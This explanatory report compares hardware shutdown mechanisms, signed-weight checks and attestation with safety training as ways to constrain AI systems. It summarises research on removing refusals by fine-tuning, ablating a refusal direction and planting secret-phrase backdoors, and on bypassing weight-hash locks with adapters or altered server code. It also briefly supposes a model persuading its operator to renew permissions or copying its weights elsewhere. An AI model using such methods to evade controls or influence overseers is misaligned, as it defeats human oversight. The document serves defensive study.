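# Hardware shutdown and read-only roots of trust compared with training as ways to constrain AI systems

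## What is the difference between constraining an AI in hardware and by training?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be limited by training its model or by restricting the hardware that runs it. The model is a very large set of numbers, learned from data, that turns a user's request into an answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, keep to stated limits and accept correction. Because a model needs a chip to run, engineers can also limit the system by building a chip that runs only with permission, or only with software that carries an approved signature.

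The case for hardware constraints is that a circuit is separate from the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can remove it by changing those numbers. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) add that training and filters control what a model says but leave its underlying capability in place, and call for enforcement below anything the model can reach. The argument is sound but narrower than it first appears, and explaining its limits requires a few terms from machine learning and chip design.

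### What training changes

The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines a model's weights as numerical parameters that help determine its output for a given input. The simplest model has one weight and multiplies the input by it, so with a weight of 2, an input of 3 gives 6. A large language model has billions of weights and a more complicated formula, but it too does arithmetic on an input and stored numbers.

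Training sets the weights by gradient descent. Suppose the right answer for the input 3 is 9. The toy model gives 6, so its squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18. Because the slope is negative, a slightly larger weight would lower the error. The training program raises the weight by a small amount, say 0.01 × 18 = 0.18, from 2 to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54, closer to 9. In a real model, the program computes a slope for every weight at once and repeats the step over many examples.

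Safety training is the same procedure with different examples. When the request is for a nerve agent recipe, the trainers mark refusal as the better answer, and the training steps make refusal more likely. This produces a tendency in the weights rather than a separate rule that someone could lock.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A law firm might train a general model on a few thousand of its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. The same process can also train a model to stop refusing requests, so it matters who has the weights. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, separates closed models, which users reach only through the developer's interface, from open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but nobody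 can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### What a chip can hold fixed

Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The Nvidia H100 is a common one in data centres. Firmware is low-level software that is stored on the device itself and runs beneath the operating system. For example, firmware sets up an accelerator's memory when the power comes on. Because firmware is software, the manufacturer can replace it with an update.

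Some memory on a chip cannot be rewritten. In mask read-only memory (mask ROM), the stored bits are part of the circuit pattern printed at the factory, so changing a bit means making a different chip. One-time fuses and antifuses leave the factory blank, and each can be written once, irreversibly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes storing the key that a chip uses to check permissions in mask ROM, because a key written later into antifuses could be misconfigured, accidentally or deliberately. It suggests antifuses for counting used permissions, because an attacker cannot reverse the count and one bit per daily permission takes only about 2,000 bits over five years.

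Two tools from cryptography, hash functions and digital signatures, let such a small fixed memory control much larger things. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single sentence or weights that fill several hard disks. Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different string. A digital signature shows who approved a file or a message. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot forge one. A phone checks a signature when it accepts an update from its maker and rejects one from a stranger. A chip that checks signatures needs only the public key, so, as Petrie notes, an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret in it.

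Mechanisms of this kind are common outside AI. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives as examples the iPhone, whose security module allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems, and the "trusted platform module" that many video games rely on to prevent cheating. Both depend on a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct and that serves as the starting point for every later check.

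*Governable AI* (2025) argues that cryptographic guarantees hold no matter how intelligent an AI adversary is, as long as the mathematical assumptions are true and the secret keys stay secret. A 256-bit key, for example, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for any computer to try. But either condition could fail. Petrie warns that quantum computers might break the common public-key methods, so he would mix several kinds on one chip. Private keys sit on computers that people run, and intelligence may help an attacker a good deal in getting them.

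### The argument as a formula

Write *x* for the input, *w* for the weights, *f* for the model's computation and *y* for what leaves the system. Then

*y* = *g* · *f*(*x*; *w*), with *g* equal to 0 or 1.

The chip sets *g*. If *g* is 1, the model's answer comes out; if *g* is 0, nothing does. (In a real chip the computation would stop partway or never start, so the multiplication is shorthand.)

Fine-tuning replaces *w* with other weights *w′*, so the output becomes *g* · *f*(*x*; *w′*). *g* stays the same because it does not depend on the weights. If *g* is 0, the output is 0 for every *w′*. The gradient of *g* with respect to the weights is also zero, so gradient descent cannot loosen the restriction. A trained refusal, by contrast, is a property of *f*(*x*; *w*) for certain inputs, and anyone who can choose *w′* can look for weights that lack it.

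The argument for hardware needs a second premise, that the person or program under constraint cannot write to the gate, because being outside the weights is not enough to make a constraint hold. A filter program that screens a model's answers is also outside the weights and survives any amount of fine-tuning. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter gives little protection once the model is public, because whoever runs the model can disable the filter. The formula fits both the filter and the circuit, but they differ in who can set *g*. Ma and Forzani assume that the adversary cannot set it. Their adversary may run code on the host computer, rewrite the chip's drivers and even hold the chip in hand, but cannot alter its circuits, and the throttle has no interface that software can see.

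The weights *w* can also affect *g* indirectly. They shape what a model says, and what it says may sway the person who decides whether the chip keeps running. A model that persuaded its operator to renew a permission would have changed *g* without altering the hardware. The claim that *g* is "not a function of *w*" is therefore true of the circuit but may not be true of the organisation around it.

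The gate's independence from the model makes it durable, but also prevents it from distinguishing dangerous uses from harmless ones. Because *g* doesn't depend on the weights *w*, it has the same value for a model that refuses to help with a nerve agent and for a copy with that refusal trained out. It doesn't depend on the input *x* either, so it can't block a request for a pathogen without also blocking a request for a cake recipe. Training can teach a model to separate the two requests, though imperfectly. A hardware switch relies on a separate judgement that something dangerous is happening. The hardware designers acknowledge this. Petrie leaves how anyone decides on authorisation out of his paper, and Ma and Forzani treat detection as a separate research problem. In Ma and Forzani's comparison of safeguards, shutting down a whole chip makes sense only when the threat is certain and severe,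 because the shutdown also stops harmless work.

One way to make the gate less blind is a hash check. Let *H* be the hash function and *h* the hash of an approved set of weights, and let

*g*(*w*) = 1 if *H*(*w*) = *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Now *g* does depend on *w*, which changes the first result. Fine-tuning can close the gate but cannot open it. Such a chip would reject a model whose refusals someone had trained away, but it would also reject a version in which the developer had fixed a flaw, until someone approved the new hash. It would still run an approved model that was dangerous from the start, or one that was misbehaving because of a cleverly worded prompt, since a prompt changes *x*, not *w*. A hash identifies a file but carries no information about how the model in it behaves, so the check is only as good as the testing done before approval.

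### Who the constraint has to hold against

The second premise, that the constrained party cannot set *g*, is true of some parties and false of others. Five matter here.

1. An outsider who has the weights, by download or by theft. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so that tamper-resistant training can at best make the work onerous. This person also chooses the chip, and a gate on someone else's chip is no obstacle.

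2. A customer of a fine-tuning service, who uploads examples and gets the use of an altered model without ever holding its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues stripped a closed model of its safety training by this route. The customer never comes near the chip, so physical tampering drops out. But a hash check fits badly here: every customer's model has a new hash, and the provider would presumably approve them all as a matter of routine.

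3. An operator with physical possession of the chips. Petrie designs mainly against a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more; his harder case is a state that attacks openly. Ordinary products set the bar much lower. According to CNAS, their makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand.

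4. The developer. It trains the weights, decides what counts as safe and might well hold the signing keys, in which case the gate constrains everybody else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists AI developers and governments among those with a strong motive to tamper. Petrie's remedy for stolen keys, a quorum of independent parties who must sign together, would also keep a developer from acting alone.

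5. The model itself, when it works as an agent that runs commands and edits files to complete a task. Ma and Forzani compare it to an insider: it has real permissions, and it runs in the same software as the limits on it. This is the party for which the hardware argument is strongest, because a program cannot rewire the chip it runs on. It might still copy its weights to a different chip.

Most proposals have one or two of these parties in mind. Ma and Forzani complain that earlier hardware schemes focused on people who should not have the chips, and did little about cases where an honest person starts a model that then acts against that person's intentions. This complaint seems fair. The same circuit may guard against both smugglers and the model, but a smuggler has years of undisturbed physical access to the chip, while the model may have only a few hours and an internet connection.

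### Three things people call a "kill switch"

In public debate, "kill switch" refers to at least three separate mechanisms, only one of which is the gate in the argument above. A September 2026 USA TODAY explainer describes the term as a catch-all for any guardrail, in software or hardware, that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by an AI agent.

The first is a developer's software control over its own service. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, large AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access to it and shut it down. Government officials would give the order and the company would carry it out, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late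 November 2026. Here *g* is a line in the developer's code, so the developer can act quickly and cut off as little as a single account, but it can't use this control to stop a copy of the weights that runs elsewhere.

Cutting the power or the network at a site is cruder. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA TODAY that for one building this "could be trivially easy". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that staff have to disconnect the backup power supply as well as the main one, and that outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, perhaps with thermal imaging. Cutting the power also shuts down everything else in the building, which is a reason to keep other important computing out of AI data centres. Staff could instead unplug only certain servers, with cameras or inspectors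 to verify it. All of these methods require someone on site who is willing to carry them out.

The formula describes a circuit inside the chip. Petrie's version is a dead-man's switch, which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving. He chose that form because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, counts the suspension of cloud accounts among the controls already in use but calls enforcement embedded in hardware "largely theoretical". Some of the underlying technology does exist, since CNAS reports that some chip firms sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips contain no kill switch and should not. Advocates of a hardwired switch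 want it to be permanent and out of the user's hands, but NVIDIA calls such a switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The company does accept optional software that the customer controls.

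## How easily can trained behaviour be undone?

Researchers have used as few as ten examples to train models to stop refusing harmful requests, and they have also done it with data that contained nothing harmful. Some defences help, but none has yet made refusals permanent. For factual knowledge, the best defence so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

### Why no weight is protected

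In symbols, each step of gradient descent is

*w′* = *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*).

Here *L* is the loss, or error on the training examples, ∇*L*(*w*) is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and *η* is the step size. The rule changes any weight whose slope isn't zero, whether that weight matters for refusing or for French grammar. Someone who fine-tunes a model can freeze certain weights, but that is a setting in their own training program, not a property of the model.

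Suppose a one-weight model multiplies its weight *w* by a score *x* for how risky a request looks, and refuses when the result is above 5. With *w* = 2, a dangerous request with *x* = 3 gives 6, so the model refuses. Someone then fine-tunes it on a harmless request with *x* = 1, for which the right output is 0. The model outputs 2, so the squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to *w* is also 4. With a learning rate of *η* = 0.1, one training step lowers the weight from 2 to 1.6. The dangerous request now gives 4.8, so the model answers it, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing dangerous.

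Real fine-tuning has the same gap. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the usual loss as

*L*(*w*) = −Σ log *p*(*aᵢ* | *uᵢ*; *w*),

where *uᵢ* is a request in the new data, *aᵢ* is the desired answer and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss is low when the model finds the desired answers likely. It has no term for requests outside the data, so a model can lose its refusals without any penalty.

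Whoever runs the training can add such a term. In the toy model, the error on the harmless request is *w*², and the error on the dangerous one is (3*w* − 6)². Their sum is smallest at *w* = 1.8, where the dangerous request scores 5.4 and the model still refuses it. Qi and colleagues tried this in practice by mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on 100 harmful examples alone, the model gave fully harmful answers to 91.8% of test requests. Adding 100 refusals reduced this to 23.0%, still well above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. The remedy depends on the person doing the training, and an attacker would leave the refusals out.

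### Where refusal sits in the model

Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A "direction" is a pattern across that list that can be present more or less strongly. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each one they found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. When they erased it, the model answered harmful requests it had previously refused, with little effect on its other abilities. When they added it, the model also refused harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

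Later work complicates this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of vague ones, and finds a different direction for each, with a shared core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated refusing from recognising harm. An attack could suppress the refusal without removing the internal signal that the request was harmful.

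Something similar seems to happen in fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples. The model had refused every harmful request in their test before the fine-tuning, but answered most of them afterwards. They then copied the last layer's activations from the original model into the altered one, which restored 96.9% of the original margin of refusal over compliance at the first word of the answer. The altered model still had the signal to refuse, but its signal to comply had become stronger. Repair therefore needed little data, and ten examples of refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero.

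Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from other groups. Safety training may affect mainly the first few words of an answer, or only a sparse set of weights, or the model may revert towards its original training because that used so much more data. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them a short run of fine-tuning could undo the effect of a large amount of safety data.

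### What it costs to remove refusals

Qi and colleagues made it widely known in 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training. They wrote 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate counts only answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat took five gradient steps.

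They also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, to see what would happen when a customer had no bad intentions. Guo and colleagues repeated this on newer models with only 100 Alpaca examples.

| Study | Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
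| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |

The two studies used different judges, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Even so, it is odd that 100 harmless examples did more damage in 2026 than the Alpaca data did in 2023. The training settings are probably part of the reason. Qi and colleagues followed the official guidelines for Llama and went through their data once, while Guo and colleagues took larger steps and went through theirs five times. Qi and colleagues had found that larger steps generally did more harm.

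Guo's headline numbers need other qualifications. The Llama model also got worse at ordinary work. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, a drop that a firm checking its new model would probably notice. Qwen's score fell less, from 74.3 to 69.7, and it still gave harmful answers to most of the test requests. Both models kept refusing most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 examples with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Harmful answers were then 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, lower than before fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples they rose to 44.8% and 9.1%. These results all come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether far larger ones behave the same way.

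Extra safety training beforehand did not reliably protect the model. Guo and colleagues gave the Llama model another 256 examples of refusals, which reduced harmful answers to zero. After training on the 100 harmless examples, the rate rose to 85.7%, higher than for the model without the extra safety training. With 10,000 additional examples, it was 59.6%.

Picking the harmless data carefully didn't help much either. One theory was that the loss of safety came from a few unusual examples whose gradients pull against safety. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples that pulled against it least, the rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a loss of safety in models that take sound as input, too.

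Deliberate tampering undoes trained behaviour more effectively than accidental changes do. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and for each pair used 40 training runs to find the most damaging settings. They scored answers from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Because an attacker wants a model that still works, they discarded any altered model that had lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. Without that rule, the search produced some models that agreed to almost anything but could do little, including one whose exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

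Even with the rule in place, the worst attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74, including on the five that other researchers had specially hardened. In preliminary runs, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.93, about as high as their 8-billion-weight relatives, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model in this range.

### Training a model to resist tampering

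If ordinary safety training is this fragile, a developer might train for durability directly. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two leading attempts. The first, TAR, rehearses the attack. At each training step the program simulates a harmful fine-tuning run on the current weights, checks whether the attacked version still refuses, and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version would refuse more. In symbols, it minimises the average of

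*L*_refuse(attack(*w*))

over a set of simulated attacks, where ordinary safety training minimises *L*_refuse(*w*). If this works, the weights end up somewhere from which a few downhill steps no longer lead to harmful answers.

The second, SEAM, is designed so that an attacker who trains the model on a harmful task also makes it worse at ordinary tasks. It does this by first training the model until the gradients for the two kinds of task point in opposite directions.

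Both ideas are sensible, but they have done poorly in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. It also sharply reduced the model's exam score, from about 0.45 to 0.18, before any attack. (About 8 points of that drop came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.) The team also applied seven defences of this kind to three models each, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

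The defences did better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned the defences' settings to match. One defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, though its effect on other models was smaller. This result may matter for companies that sell fine-tuning, since they decide how long a job runs and can screen out much of the worst data, but it matters less for a model that anyone can download.

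Reported resistance to fine-tuning also tends to shrink when other researchers test it. In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent attackers have found that several hundred were enough.

Kuo and colleagues drew harmful answers out of protected models without fine-tuning them, using two simple, well-known attacks. On one set of test requests, the share of harmful answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama model rose from 2% to 73% under SEAM and from 5% to 26% under TAR. These figures are generous because a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. But they show that the protected models still had the harmful knowledge. TAR and SEAM had made it harder to reach through fine-tuning, but an attacker could reach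 it by other means.

### Knowledge the model never had

A developer could instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

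O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been left out of their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. They report that earlier safeguards fail within several hundred steps or fewer.

Another of their experiments clearly distinguishes suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. They fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. They did the same to a comparison model that had learned the dangerous material and then received "circuit breaking", a form of training that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. The comparison model's protection quickly failed. The Wikipedia text could not have taught it virology, so the knowledge must have survived circuit breaking. The filtered models'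 scores on the biology questions didn't change, because they had no such knowledge to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two accelerators, and someone who can manage 100 steps can manage thousands more for little extra money. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The biology texts and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and these cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Material on real weapons might be much harder to assemble. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the people who built the models. Hossain and colleagues searched for the strongest attack, but they tested only defences based on refusal, not filtered models.

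A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking reduced this effect, but no combination of defences they tested held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They point out that if someone can easily find the information without the model, the model may add little.

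The researchers also tried to go beyond filtering by training models on deliberately false biology. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the fake documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for tendencies, which is the limitation that matters most for the comparison with hardware. Removing toxic or generally harmful text did not give lasting protection against toxic answers or compliance with harmful requests, either in other groups' experiments or in O'Brien and colleagues' own tests of one group's models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without any precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer could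 use filtering to keep a pathogen's details out of a model but not to make the model accept correction or shutdown.

Two newer studies extend the method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reports that this gives a better trade-off, withstands adversarial fine-tuning and becomes more effective as models grow. It also warns that the trend with size might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. It calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

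*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression during the original training, using medical knowledge as the test case. With suppression alone, ordinary training still teaches the medical knowledge that suppression is meant to remove, and a large model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives. Filtering is meant to avoid this conflict by keeping medical text out of ordinary training. The evidence is still thin, because each model came from a single training run and recovery was measured by how well the model predicted medical research text after fine-tuning.

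### Who can exploit this

Anyone can try to undo the trained behaviour of an open-weight model, as often as they like. Of the defences above, only those the developer built in before release still apply.

A fine-tuning provider can try to stop customers from removing a model's refusals by inspecting their data, mixing in examples of refusals and testing the finished model, but Qi and colleagues found gaps in each of these safeguards. In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of their 100 openly harmful examples. GPT-4, used as a stricter screen, caught all of them but missed a subtler set of ten examples with no harmful content. Training on those ten raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Testing the finished model can fail too. One altered version gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the request included a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues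 told OpenAI before they published, so its checks may well have improved since. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes later attacks in which every training example looks innocent by itself. Customers can also remove refusals by accident, with data that contains nothing harmful for the provider to find.

If a developer keeps a model's weights private and offers no fine-tuning, only the developer or a thief can change them. The thief could run the altered model unless the only chips available accept only signed weights. The developer may weaken the model's refusals whenever it trains the model further, but it can test the new version before anyone uses it.

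Users of a closed model can still defeat its training with a prompt, without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues note that many studies have used prompts to get harmful material from models trained to withhold it. Much can depend on the opening words of an answer. When Guo and colleagues made one of their damaged models begin every answer with an apology, the share of harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% with no change to the weights. Developers of closed models therefore also screen inputs and outputs, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to stop many such attacks but not all.

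## Can a read-only root of trust lock a model's weights?

A chip that accepted only approved weights would not run a fine-tuned model, whether or not the fine-tuning had changed its refusals. Data-centre accelerators already check their firmware this way each time they start. Research designs have extended this check to model weights, and one company has built a model directly into the silicon. These locks fix the weights more effectively than the model's behaviour, which also depends on things outside the weight file.

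### How a chip checks its firmware

Secure boot starts from code that nobody can rewrite. In NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators (the H100 is a Hopper chip), this code sits in read-only memory and runs on a small separate processor inside the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation, in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, gives the order of events:

1. The security processor starts as soon as the power comes on and completes its own secure boot, without help from the host computer.
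2. The driver, a program on the host, tells it where to find the next piece of firmware and supplies a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware only if the check succeeds.
4. That firmware then checks and starts the larger program that manages the rest of the chip.

If an attacker swaps the large program, the firmware detects it at step 4, and if they swap the firmware too, the attack fails at step 3. Attacking an earlier step would require changing the read-only memory.

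The driver supplies the public key, so an attacker could send their own key and signature. To prevent this, a chip needs something fixed to compare the key with, such as a hash of the right key. A SHA-384 hash takes only 48 bytes of permanent memory.

A valid signature on old firmware is a further problem. Suppose the manufacturer signs version 7, finds a flaw in it and signs version 8. Version 7 still has a genuine signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. The usual remedy is to keep a minimum version number in one-time fuses. The chip then accepts firmware *F* with signature *s* only if

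Verify(*K*, *F*, *s*) = 1 and version(*F*) ≥ *n*,

where *K* is the public key and *n* is the number in the fuses. After the update, the chip burns another fuse and *n* rises permanently from 7 to 8. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a rule of this kind: customers who use the security features with version 1.8.0 or later of one Hopper firmware package cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier with NVIDIA's support. The notice leaves open whether fuses enforce the rule.

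### How a chip reports what it is running

Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but a remote user needs attestation to get evidence that it did. NVIDIA has published little about the design of its attestation, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the H100's version from patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer and the traffic between the driver and the chip.

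NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU's fuses at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. Different firmware would produce a different signing key. A report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

The checking program follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's report to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the hashes in the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

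In NVIDIA's design, the checking program belongs to the customer. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that in this mode the customer's programs can run only after attestation succeeds. This is meant to protect the customer's code and data from the company that owns the computer. Because the check belongs to the customer, it would not stop them from running a dangerous model. A regulator could read the same reports, but could block a model only if someone made the regulator's approval a condition of running it.

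Other makers' hardware has some of these parts. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes roots of trust in Google's TPU v5p and Microsoft's Azure Boost as well as in Hopper. Protected execution on the accelerator itself was rarer, at least until recently. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten accelerators and listed it only for NVIDIA's H100 and H200. *Attestable Audit* (2026) adds NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

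On all of this hardware, the manufacturer's own chain of checks stops at the firmware, and authentic firmware will run whatever weights the customer loads. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

### Extending the chain to the model

Take a model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes. The file is 16 gigabytes (GB). Its SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, and the developer signs that. When someone loads the model, a program that the chip has already checked reads all 16 GB, computes the hash and looks for a valid signature on it. In the notation used for firmware, the gate is now

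*g*(*w*) = Verify(*K*, *H*(*w*), *s*).

Fine-tuning a model changes its hash, and the chip won't load the new file unless that hash is signed with the developer's private key. A developer who fixes a fault can sign the corrected version without anyone replacing the chip. The faulty version's signature is still valid, though, so models need a minimum version number, as firmware does.

The program that computes the hash must be part of the chain. An unchecked program could load one set of weights and report the hash of another. *Attestable Audit* describes how a company can avoid this while keeping its weights secret. The server program is open source. The processor's signed report identifies that program, and the program adds the hash of the weights it has loaded. An outsider believes the hash because they have read the code that produced it. The chip's read-only memory therefore supports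 the claim about the weights only indirectly, through several layers of ordinary software that must be written correctly.

Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which creates a practical problem for hashing. Rounded to 1 byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 GB and behaves much as before, but its hash is completely different. *Attestable Audits* (2025) handles this by rounding the weights inside protected hardware, which then signs a statement linking the old hash to the new one.

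The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and uses that result for every later answer. This avoids rereading 16 GB for each question, but it relies on the hardware to stop anyone from altering the weights in memory afterwards.

A phone can't easily keep a whole language model in protected memory. *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes hiding a watermark in the model's layers and checking a few random layers periodically while the model runs. Suppose a model has 32 layers, an attacker has altered one, and each round checks four. A round misses the altered layer with probability 28/32, or 87.5%. After 20 rounds, the chance that every round has missed it is 0.875²⁰, about 7%. This assumes that a check always detects an altered layer, which may not be true for small alterations. Unlike a hash check at loading, sampling catches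 tampering only after the model has produced some answers.

### What can change while the weights stay the same

The easiest way around a hash of the weights is an adapter, the small add-on that LoRA trains. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, and *x* is the list of numbers that enters it, the original model computes *Wx*. With an adapter, it computes

*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*),

where *A* and *B* are two thin tables in a separate file. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of a common size, with eight rows in *A* and eight columns in *B*, has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The file with *W* in it hasn't changed, so its hash is still right.

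Somebody could instead add the adapter into the main table and store *W* + *BA*. Apart from rounding, this merged model gives the same answers as the model with a separate adapter, but it fails the check. A policy that covers only the main file would thus block a model in one form and allow it in another. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the adapter was enough to undo many of a Llama model's refusals.

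The server program that runs the model can also change the model's behaviour. A modified version could leave the stored weights untouched and still erase the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, so the signature has to cover the server program too.

The text given to a model is harder to control. A developer can include the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation) in the signed package, but the user's question and any documents the system looks up arrive later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when a passage in the prompt supplied the answer, and no check on the weights could have prevented that.

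Locking a model's weights also doesn't determine which tools it can use. Of two models with identical weights, one may have a calculator while the other can run commands on a company's servers. The developer can sign a list of permitted tools, but the list doesn't determine what the model does with them, or what a web page will contain when a browsing tool opens it.

A fuller policy would therefore hash several things together:

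*h* = *H*(weights, adapter, server program, system prompt, tool list).

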